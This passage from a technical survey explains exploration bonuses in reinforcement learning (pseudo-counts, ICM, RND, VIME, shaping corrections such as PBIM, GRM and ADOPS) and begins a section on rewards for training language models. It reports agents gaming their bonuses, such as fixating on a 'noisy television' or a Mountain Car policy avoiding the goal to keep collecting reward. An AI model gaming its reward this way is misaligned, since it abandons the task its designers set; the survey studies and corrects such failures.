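In a video game, the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which also rises when the agent sees similar screens. They train a *density model*, which gives every screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model were a simple table of counts, with N̂ visits to this screen out of n̂ in total, then

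ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.05 to 0.06, the pseudo-count is 0.05 × 0.94/0.01 = 4.7. If the probability rises only to 0.0501, the pseudo-count is about 475. A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus is low.

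The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 avoids division by zero. A new screen earned 0.5, and the two screens in the example would earn 0.023 and 0.0023.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, as it should. But both were only a fraction of the true counts, which were 1,285 for the far side and about 140,000 for the starting position.

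Training the density model on every screen takes the most computation. The researchers used a simple, fast model called CTS, which predicts images pixel by pixel. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examines how much a better model helps. It notes that the theory requires that training on a screen never lower that screen's probability, and that the model learn more slowly over time.

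### Errors in predicting what happens next

An agent can also reward itself for being surprised. It learns to predict the result of each action, and its bonus is the size of the error. Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult and mostly beside the point, since many changes on the screen have nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore make the prediction in a smaller set of learned features. Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, or ICM, works as follows:

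1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action the agent took between them. Training it also trains the features, which need to include only what helps to identify the action.
3. A *forward model* receives the present features and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).
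4. The bonus is proportional to the squared error, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

The forward model trains on the agent's own steps, so its error shrinks in places the agent has visited often. The method needs no density model, but the agent has to train all these networks alongside its policy.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. A3C, an actor-critic agent, never learned to reach the vest from a starting point 270 steps away, while A3C with ICM always did. From 350 steps away, A3C with ICM succeeded in two of three runs. A version of ICM that predicted pixels also learned the 270-step task but failed at the longer distance and performed poorly when random noise filled 40% of the image.

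They also trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to get through more than 30% of the level and to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early would have kept it in familiar parts of the level. It never got past a pit at 38%, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent received no reward for surprise beyond the pit because it never saw that part of the level. A novelty bonus rewards new states only once the agent has reached them, so something else, usually random variation in its actions, has to produce the first visit.

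### Predicting a random network

Errors in predicting the next state can stay high for reasons other than novelty, such as randomness in the environment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid this by giving the agent a prediction problem whose answer never changes. They create a *target network* with random parameters and never train it. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's output f(s) for the states the agent visits. The bonus is

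‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f̂(s) is the predictor's output. The target's output has no meaning of its own. What matters is that the predictor has practised on familiar states and not on new ones.

In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, and the bonus would then vanish even in unvisited states. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so the predictor did not simply generalise from the zeros.

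This method, known as RND, takes little compute because calculating the bonus requires a single pass through the networks and only the predictor needs training. The scale of the error varies between games and over time, so the agent divides the error by a running estimate of how much its intrinsic returns vary. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes a successor that aims to make the bonus more consistent and its decay easier to analyse.

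Burda and colleagues also estimate the values of novelty rewards and task rewards separately, then add the estimates together. This lets returns for novelty continue past the end of a game, so that the agent doesn't avoid a dangerous jump just because dying would cut off future novelty. Returns for the task still stop when the game ends, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. The two kinds of reward can also have different discount factors. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the novelty discount factor as well made it worse.

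### Paying for information

A large prediction error doesn't always mean that the agent has learned something. *Information gain* measures the learning directly, as the change in the agent's beliefs after a step. Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME, uses the bonus

KL(beliefs after the step ‖ beliefs before it)

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the step changes nothing.

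This bonus shrinks as the agent collects more data. Suppose the agent is estimating the average effect of an action from N noisy, normally distributed measurements and has no other information. The expected information gain from one more measurement is ½ ln(1 + 1/N), which is 0.347 after one measurement, 0.048 after ten and 0.005 after a hundred. For large N it is about 1/(2N), so it falls faster than the count bonus of β/√N.

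For a robot, the beliefs concern how its movements change its state. VIME represents them with a *Bayesian neural network*, which stores a range of plausible values for every parameter. Computing exactly how each new step changes these ranges is usually impossible, so VIME approximates the result with one update per step. This still takes more computation than calculating a prediction error. A simpler related method trains several ordinary models on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. *CIG* (2026) compares its newer measure of information gain with alternatives that include a bonus of this kind.

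Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, using ten random seeds. In one of them, a running robot received no reward until it had moved forward five units. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never reached the goal in any task, while VIME succeeded in most runs. Using the same network's prediction error as the bonus did not work well either. In Pathak and colleagues' Doom maze, VIME's average score was 46% and ICM's was 100%, but the two methods used different learning algorithms.

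### Progress on Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have used Montezuma's Revenge more than any other game to judge novelty bonuses. Its first level has 24 rooms, and the rewards are often hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames of play. Bellemare and colleagues' version of DQN, which used pseudo-counts, learned to get through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames. By 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points.

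Burda and colleagues then trained PPO with and without RND on six games with sparse rewards. Most runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. The table shows the average scores at the end of training.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
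| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, this was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even an agent trained on the bonus alone found more than half the rooms, because picking up keys and opening doors led to new places. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! none of the agents found a positive reward.

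RND was also poor at planning far ahead. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to open two final doors. The level has only four keys for six doors, and each key works once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut. Opening those doors brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for eventually seeing the last room was too weak to make the agent save its keys.

### Did the gains extend to other games?

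By this time, published results were hard to compare. The RND agent had trained on about twenty times as many frames as the pseudo-count agent and used a different learning algorithm. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved DQN with three-step targets and prioritised replay. They tested RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow with *ε-greedy* exploration, which picks the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random moves. They trained each version five times on each game, for 200 million frames per run.

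They first chose the best settings for Montezuma's Revenge. The best β ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN, because the raw bonuses are on different scales. RND and both kinds of older pseudo-count all scored close to 5,000, far above ε-greedy, with RND no better than the pseudo-counts. ICM was only slightly better than ε-greedy.

On the six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses gave no visible advantage overall, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 Atari games, each bonus helped in some and did about as much harm in others. Scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the full training, show how mixed the effects were:

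| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 31,272 | 16,167 | 32,358 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues chose new settings for RND and CTS on five other games, because the poor results elsewhere might have come from choosing the original settings on a single unusual game. The overall result was the same. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the games with sparse rewards either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

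They suggest that Rainbow may already do part of what a bonus does, since prioritised replay repeats rare, surprising steps. Some of the games were also hard only for older agents, such as Venture, where the table shows Rainbow scoring 1,460 without any bonus. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) similarly reports that DreamerV2, which trains inside its own learned model of the game, used no exploration bonus but did about as well as Rainbow with ICM on Montezuma's Revenge.

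The study compares the bonuses more fairly than it compares the complete methods. For example, it left out RND's separate value estimates, which Burda and colleagues needed to combine returns with different endings and discount factors. It is still good evidence that a high score on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor guide to how well a bonus will work elsewhere.

### Where novelty bonuses stand now

The most successful Atari agents of this kind combined several types of novelty. *Never Give Up* multiplies a bonus for states that are new within the current episode by a factor from RND, which measures novelty over the agent's lifetime. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025), *Never Give Up* was the first algorithm to earn points in Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-designed features. Its successor, Agent57, added a controller that adjusts the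 learning for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates Agent57's success in 57 games to 2020, but still describes assigning credit over long delays as hard.

No bonus has been best on every task in recent comparisons. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM consistently beat RND on DoorKey, a set of grid tasks with a key and a door, although RND beats ICM on Montezuma's Revenge. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) found that both bonuses could slow learning in simulated robot tasks with frequent rewards, where there is less need to explore.

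*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested RND without the *entropy bonus* that PPO usually includes, an extra reward for keeping its actions varied. PPO with RND performed poorly without this bonus in four simplified Atari games. This fits the Mario result, since a novelty bonus can't reward a discovery until varied actions have produced it.

There is also a newer objection to training a policy on novelty at all. The bonus at each place disappears as the agent learns to reach it, so the policy is always chasing a moving target. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, keep RND's error as a measure of novelty but use it to guide a search instead:

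1. Many copies of the game, for example 32, each make a short series of random moves.
2. The program picks a winner from the copies that are still alive. The winner is the copy with the highest score so far, and if several are level, the one whose state has the largest RND error.
3. Copies that have died restart from the winner's position. From time to time, all the copies do.
4. If every copy dies, the program returns them all to an earlier saved position.

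Novelty only breaks ties here, so it can never outweigh the score, and the method needs no β. When rewards are sparse, most copies have the same score, so novelty usually decides between them.

The search found high-scoring paths in about a tenth of the game steps that standard novelty bonuses needed. Because it produces paths rather than a policy, Mhammedi and Cohan trained agents on those paths by gradually moving the starting point back from the end, as Salimans and Chen did with a human demonstration. The resulting policies set records on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. The same approach solved simulated robot-hand tasks using only camera images and sparse rewards.

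The search needs a simulator that can save any position and return to it, but the finished policies don't. Restoring a saved position is often impractical for a physical robot. An agent that has to learn entirely in the real world can't jump back to its most promising position, so it needs a policy that can get there.

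## When novelty rewards mislead and how they are corrected

A novelty bonus should fade as the agent becomes familiar with a place, but in some places it never does. The standard example is a *noisy television*, a screen that shows random pictures. Suppose the screen shows a random digit from 0 to 9 at every step, and the bonus is the squared error of the agent's prediction. The best prediction is the average, 4.5, and its squared error averages 8.25 however long the agent watches. The bonus for everything predictable in the room falls to zero, so eventually only the screen gives a bonus. Even a small bonus can then outweigh the task reward, because the agent can collect it forever.

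### Noisy televisions, blank walls and forgotten frontiers

In 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a noisy television in a simulated maze to show how novelty rewards can mislead an agent. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors can become "addicted" to the flashing images and neglect its task, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). An agent learning to play Pokémon ran into a version of this problem without a deliberate trap, because the game's images of bushes are naturally noisy.

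*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reproduced the failure with eight states in a row. The agent starts at one end, and the only task reward is at the other. In the second and third states it can also "watch television", which moves it to one of those two states at random. The agent's model predicts every other move correctly after seeing it once, but it predicts the result of watching television correctly only half the time. When the bonus for watching averaged 1 per step or more, the agent reliably settled in those two states and earned almost no task reward.

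Visit counts and RND measure how familiar the current state is, so they cope better with a television that has a fixed set of pictures, each of which eventually becomes familiar. An endless supply of new pictures would still keep the agent watching. RND also misleads the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent starts taking risks near deadly enemies once the easy novelty runs out, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

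Rewarding the agent for accurate predictions causes the opposite failure, since it can earn reward by staring at a blank wall, which is easy to predict. Lidayan and colleagues point out that penalising surprise makes sense where unpredictable things are dangerous, as when a driverless car is near an erratic driver. But if the penalty also covers harmless surprises, such as changing advertisements in Times Square, a driverless taxi will make needless detours to avoid them.

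Novelty bonuses can also make an agent abandon a promising area, which researchers call *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors, explores part of the left one, and then happens to go right. The states it has already visited on the left no longer give a bonus, and it has never received one for the states beyond them. If the agent kept an exact table of action counts and values, the untried actions at the edge of the explored part would still draw it back. If it uses a neural network, training mostly on the right-hand corridor since then may have erased both those values and what it had learned about the way back.

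Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues built Go-Explore to fix this. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how to get back to each, treating similar screens as one place. It repeatedly picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. In a simulator, it can return by restoring a saved position. The program can therefore resume exploring from a frontier even after spending a long time elsewhere. Go-Explore still depends on a sensible definition of a place, because a noisy television would fill the archive if every picture counted as a new place.

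### Varied observations and useful evidence

A noisy television offers variety without evidence. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, make this distinction precise with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a choice that it can't undo:

- In *inspection* mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves its display off.
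- In *play* mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps responding to button presses with random digits and colours.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It already knows the probabilities behind the display, so watching the display teaches it nothing.

Viteri and colleagues then define one policy as exploring at least as well as another if a procedure, which may use random numbers, can turn the first policy's history into one that the second might have produced from the start. In every possible world, the resulting histories must have the same probabilities as if the second policy had produced them, to any accuracy required. A world is one possible answer to whether and when the alarm rings, and the procedure must work without information about which world is real. The first policy may collect data for longer than the second.

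A history from inspection mode passes this test because it already contains the alarm observations, and a random number generator can supply the display's digits and colours. A history from play mode fails because, even after a million silent steps, the alarm may never ring or may ring on the next step, and the history is the same in both cases. Any procedure must therefore give the startup answer "yes" with the same probability in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error is (1 − s)/2, so always inspecting is strictly better than any policy that sometimes plays.

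Several well-known bonuses nevertheless favour playing:

| Bonus | Policy that earns the most |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, added up over 64 or more steps | Always play |
| Surprise, −log₂ of an observation's predicted probability, discounted | Always play |
| Empowerment (how much actions can influence a later observation), discounted | Always play |
| Information gain, discounted | Always inspect |

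The pseudo-count bonus favours play because inspection produces at most two nonzero observations in the whole history, while the display keeps producing every possible observation. The surprise bonus rewards the display's randomness even though the agent knows the exact probabilities. Researchers had already noticed in 2013 that rewarding surprise attracts an agent to noise. The new result identifies every optimal policy in this environment for every discount factor below 1.

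Three other objectives failed in separate small problems, where one action at the start reveals an unknown fact. An agent rewarded for spreading its visits evenly over states never took that action. Under the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards varied actions and outcomes, an agent following the best policy took it only a third of the time. With DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills, the agent took it at most half the time.

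Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs works better, but it matters how the change is measured. Suppose the agent is uncertain about four coin flips, so 16 combinations are equally likely. One option reveals all four results at once. The other reveals three results one at a time and never the fourth. The first option is better because it provides 4 bits of information, while the second provides 3. Now suppose the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Learning all four results at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the others by the same total, for a bonus of 1.875. Learning one result rules out half the remaining combinations and always gives a bonus of 1, so the second option earns a total of 3, more than the first, even though the agent learns less.

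Undiscounted total information gain never has this fault if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. In that case, a policy that explores strictly better always gains more information. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Viteri and colleagues assume that the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing and that each successive delay is half as likely as the one before. Every policy then gains 2 bits in total, because a long enough silence makes it almost certain that the alarm will never ring. The undiscounted total therefore can't distinguish inspection from play. Discounted information gain still favours inspection because it gives the answer sooner.

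They also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration. It sums the errors in reproducing a long list of other histories, but no general algorithm can calculate it. A simplified version did better than a belief-based bonus on 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, but had shown no advantage in an earlier benchmark.

All these results concern the policy that maximises the bonus exactly, and an agent in training may behave differently. It may never find that policy, or, if it can restart the machine, it may try both modes and keep the evidence from each. The results also depend on the choice being permanent. If the agent could inspect first and turn the display on afterwards, it wouldn't lose any information by playing with it.

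### When information has value

The test in the alarm environment treats all evidence alike, but an agent with a task needs only evidence that helps it make better decisions. Lidayan and colleagues therefore measure information by its effect on future task rewards. They treat the agent's history h as part of its situation, and define V(s, h) as the return the best possible learner would expect from state s after that history. This value has two parts:

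V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The first part is the *value of opportunity*, which depends on where the agent is. The second is the *value of information*, which depends on what it has learned. A bonus helps when it rises with one of these values and the agent's own estimates have missed it. A distance-based shaping reward supplies missing value of opportunity, while a novelty bonus is meant to supply missing value of information. Watching television produces plenty of novelty, but none of it helps the agent earn more, so its value of information is zero.

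The main example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a reward of 21 per step. It can also move to a nearby bush, at a penalty of 5. The bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step and a 90% chance of providing nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420.

If the caterpillar goes to the bush and takes one bite, it learns which case is true. It can then stay if there is food and go back if there isn't. The value of being at the bush before the first bite is

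0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

After paying 5 and waiting one step, this is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, so exploring is better than staying.

Many common algorithms leave this out because they evaluate each policy as if they would never revise it. "Go to the bush and stay there" is worth only 280 on average, so such a learner stays on the weed forever. A bonus for trying the bush can make up for the omitted value. But whether exploring is right depends on the prior probability that a bush is empty. If every bush were known to be empty, the same bonus would only waste the caterpillar's time.

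The value of information, as Lidayan and colleagues define it, can also be negative. If a caterpillar on the weed has already found the bush empty, it can expect 420, compared with 600 if it hasn't looked. The definition counts both the benefit of avoiding further trips and the bad news that the bush is empty.

### Potentials that depend on the agent's history

Knowing what a bonus should measure doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting an imperfect version of it. Lidayan and colleagues address this by extending potential-based shaping, in which gains and losses of potential cancel and so leave the best policy unchanged. Their potential φ can depend on the agent's entire history:

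F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

The potential could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited. One guarantee applies to training learning algorithms, and another applies to training ordinary policies.

The first guarantee concerns *meta-learning*, in which an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. Any history-based potential leaves the best learning strategy unchanged, and no other kind of bonus can guarantee this for every set of tasks. Lidayan and colleagues tested this on pairs of slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, with ten pulls per pair. An agent rewarded for sticking with the first machine to pay out did so even when that machine was the worse one. Using the count of those pulls as a potential instead sped up learning without causing this mistake.

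In ordinary reinforcement learning, the potential must also be bounded and never decrease. For an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaping rewards add up to

γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ), where n = N

The second term is the same for every policy, so a policy can gain an unfair advantage only by raising the potential during the episode. Since the potential never falls and has an upper limit, its increases must eventually become smaller than any chosen ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return has a task return less than ε below the best possible. The proof doesn't show how long this takes. It also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the program has to add the remaining shaping rewards to its last step.

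Lidayan and colleagues tested this guarantee on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to build up speed by first driving up the slope opposite the goal. The agent loses 1 per step, for up to 200 steps. They trained PPO ten times with each of three extra rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- A reward for the present distance made the car explore further at first, but it then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward.
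- The present distance as an ordinary potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't help learning. The car may have been put off by the loss of potential each time it rolled back.
- The greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, used as a history-based potential, helped the car reach the goal sooner without making it avoid the goal.

The greatest distance so far never decreases, so the agent loses nothing when the car rolls back to gain speed. But the designers already knew that moving further up either slope was useful, so the experiment doesn't show that a general novelty bonus would have worked as well.

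A prediction error rises and falls, so it doesn't meet the condition. For the television problem, Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials, a fixed model's error in the present state and the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves. The agent then found the reward faster than with no bonus and didn't get stuck at the television. This worked partly because they had set the fixed model's errors by hand to be largest in the half of the row nearest the goal.

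### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Designing a suitable potential for every bonus takes work. *Potential-based intrinsic motivation*, or PBIM, converts an existing bonus automatically. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced the method, and Forbes and colleagues extended it later that year. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it has to pay them all back. If F(t) is the bonus at step t and the episode has N steps, the shaping reward on the last step is

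−[F(0)/γᴺ⁻¹ + F(1)/γᴺ⁻² + … + F(N − 2)/γ]

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting of the later subtraction, so the discounted bonuses add up to zero over the episode. A second version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus during the episode.

The best policy stays the same as long as the episode ends and the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses don't depend on later actions, but most forms of empowerment do.

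*Generalised reward matching*, or GRM, lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. The program must subtract every bonus exactly once, never before the agent receives it, and with the same adjustment for discounting. One simple choice is a fixed delay of D steps:

F′(t) = F(t) − F(t − D)/γᴰ

With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, GRM gives a bonus of 0.5 and subtracts 0.553 ten steps later. On the last step, it subtracts any bonuses it has not yet cancelled. A delay of zero cancels each bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM includes every potential-based method.

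In tests on Cliff Walking and DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door, PBIM and GRM both kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases they sped up training. Some versions of GRM did better than both PBIM and the unmodified bonus.

These tasks are short, and cancelling the bonuses is a much bigger problem in long ones. If an agent receives a bonus of 0.5 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode and γ is 0.99, PBIM subtracts about 11,500 from the reward on the last step. The two amounts have the same discounted value at the start, but a neural network would have to learn from an enormous penalty that has almost nothing to do with the latest action. A short delay avoids such a large penalty, but then the bonus can encourage only a few steps of progress before it is cancelled.

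Lidayan and colleagues object to the repayment because what the agent learned in an episode is still useful after the episode ends. A more basic problem is that if the bonuses from each course of action add up to zero, an agent with accurate value estimates has no reason to prefer an unfamiliar one. PBIM and GRM can therefore encourage exploration only until the agent's estimates account for the repayment.

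### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge. None of them did better than RND without correction. A third method in the comparison, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), multiplies the bonus by a factor that falls in equal steps from 1 to 0. PIES protects the best policy because the agent eventually learns from the task reward alone, but this works only if enough training remains for it to unlearn any bad habits.

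Their alternative, ADOPS, leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which action is best. It uses separate estimates of the task return and the intrinsic return. Let V_E be the best task return from the present state, and Q_E the best task return after a particular action. Let V_I be the largest intrinsic return that the agent can collect while still following a best policy for the task. If the action is worse for the task, the program adds this correction to its bonus F:

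min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε)

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the best action has a task return of 1 and an intrinsic return of 0.3, for a total of 1.3. Another action has a task return of 0.8, and no further bonuses follow it. If its own bonus is 0.6, its total is 1.4, and the agent would choose it. The correction is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 − ε, or just below −0.1, which brings the total down to just under 1.3. If the bonus is only 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the correction is zero.

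For an action that is best for the task, the correction can only raise the bonus:

max(0, V_I − γV_I(s′) − F)

This keeps every best action equally attractive. The agent can still earn more intrinsic reward from some actions than from others, as in the example with bonuses of 0.4 and 0.3, so the encouragement to explore doesn't have to cancel out. This approach also works when the episode doesn't end and when bonuses depend on later actions.

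No potential-based reward could produce all these corrections. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that only potential-based rewards are safe for every possible task, because ADOPS uses the values of the particular task. Its formula requires the exact optimal values, but a real agent has only its critics' estimates, which are least reliable before it has found any reward. Even so, ADOPS did better on Montezuma's Revenge than both plain RND and the other corrected versions.

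### Adjusting the bonus to serve the task

Instead of making every bonus safe, a program can adjust the bonuses during training according to how much task reward the agent earns. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) express this as a constraint in their method, EIPO. Among the policies with the highest possible task return, it looks for the one with the highest combined return:

maximise J_total(π), subject to J_task(π) = the highest possible J_task

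where J is the expected return under each kind of reward. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that EIPO automatically lowers the importance of intrinsic rewards when the agent no longer needs to explore. A program can't know the highest possible task return in advance, though, so the constraint is only approximate during training. Forbes and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and that it needs additional networks and computation.

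A program can also learn the intrinsic reward itself. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use one network for the policy, with parameters θ, and another for the intrinsic reward, with parameters η. Each round has two updates:

θ′ = θ + a × (gradient of J_total with respect to θ)

η′ = η + b × (gradient of J_task at θ′ with respect to η)

where a and b are step sizes. The policy learns from both rewards, but the intrinsic reward changes only in ways that improve the task return. The second gradient comes from the chain rule. It combines the effect of η on the policy update with the effect of the new policy on the task return. If a larger bonus for picking up a key would shift the policy towards doing so, and this would earn more task reward, the bonus rises.

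Measuring the new policy's return would normally require another episode. The method instead reuses the first episode and reweights its actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose them.

Zheng and colleagues added the learned intrinsic reward to A2C on 15 Atari games and to PPO on simulated robots, and it improved results in most of these tasks. It did better than a constant reward for staying alive and, on Atari, than a count-based bonus. They picked Atari games in which A2C already performed well without learning too quickly, so the experiments don't test the hardest exploration problems. If every episode's task return is zero, the estimated gradient for the intrinsic reward's parameters, η, is also zero, and the intrinsic reward can't improve.

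Nguyen and Nguyen's method, ACWI, keeps a standard curiosity bonus but learns how much weight to give it in each state:

r = task reward + α β(s) × bonus

The constant α sets the overall scale, and a small network outputs β(s), which ranges from 0.1 to 2. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task return that follows. A curiosity bonus in the part of a maze that usually leads to the goal therefore gets more weight than an equal bonus in a dead end.

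ACWI was tested against five fixed curiosity weights on five grid tasks, with five random seeds each. On the four tasks with keys or doors, it matched or beat the best fixed-weight results and learned more steadily. In two of them, DoorKey and a task with red and blue doors, most of the weights β(s) fell towards 0.1 late in training, when the agent no longer needed much curiosity. ACWI had no clear advantage in a large empty room where the agent almost never reached the goal at first. The task return was nearly always zero, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and β(s) stayed close to its starting value.

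Correlation can also be misleading. A learner would often see a noisy television next to the goal shortly before a reward, so the television's bonus might get more weight even though watching it doesn't help. Bahrpeyma adds that it remains unclear how fast a shaping reward can adapt without making the learner unstable.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, avoid adding the two kinds of reward together. Their method, IRPO, uses intrinsic rewards to find the task reward, and then uses only the task reward to improve the main policy:

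1. It makes several copies of the main policy, called the base policy, and gives each copy a different intrinsic reward.
2. Each copy makes N updates using only its intrinsic reward.
3. The program measures how a small change in each updated copy would affect its task return.
4. It uses the chain rule to trace these effects back through the N updates to the base policy. Copies with higher task returns count for more.

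The base policy becomes a good starting point for the copies, but it can still perform poorly on the task itself. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x. The task return is highest at x = 0, the intrinsic return is highest at x = −2, and each update closes 20% of the remaining distance to −2. IRPO then moves the base policy to about x = 4.1, because five updates from there lead to 0. IRPO returns the best updated copy, which can be optimal only if N intrinsic updates from some base policy can produce the best policy for the task.

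Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine tasks, including mazes for a simulated four-legged robot and a reaching task for a robot arm, with ten runs each. The intrinsic rewards drew the copies towards different distant parts of the environment. IRPO had the best final results in seven tasks and tied with one or two other methods in the other two. A successor to RND, which adds its bonus to the task reward, barely outperformed PPO in the three grid tasks and failed completely with the robot arm.

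Exploring with several copies uses a lot of experience, so simpler methods sometimes learned faster but ended up with worse policies. With two updates per copy, IRPO explored too little, while ten updates took more experience than five without improving the result. When Cho and Tran replaced the intrinsic rewards with the outputs of a random network, performance fell in one maze but stayed about the same in another. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from sending the copies in different directions, regardless of what the intrinsic rewards measure.

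## Step-by-step rewards in training language models

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, each action is the choice of the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The model has already learned from a great deal of text, so it can usually solve some of its training problems from the start, but a correct final answer is weak evidence about any one line of a long solution. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if a checking program (the *verifier*) accepts it and 0 if not. A *process reward* is given for an intermediate step.

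### One reward for every token

GRPO, the training method in which a model makes several attempts at each problem, needs no value estimates. If R_g is the reward of solution g and R̄ is the group's average reward, the advantage of the solution is

A_g = (R_g − R̄) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training update makes every token of the solution more or less probable in proportion to A_g.

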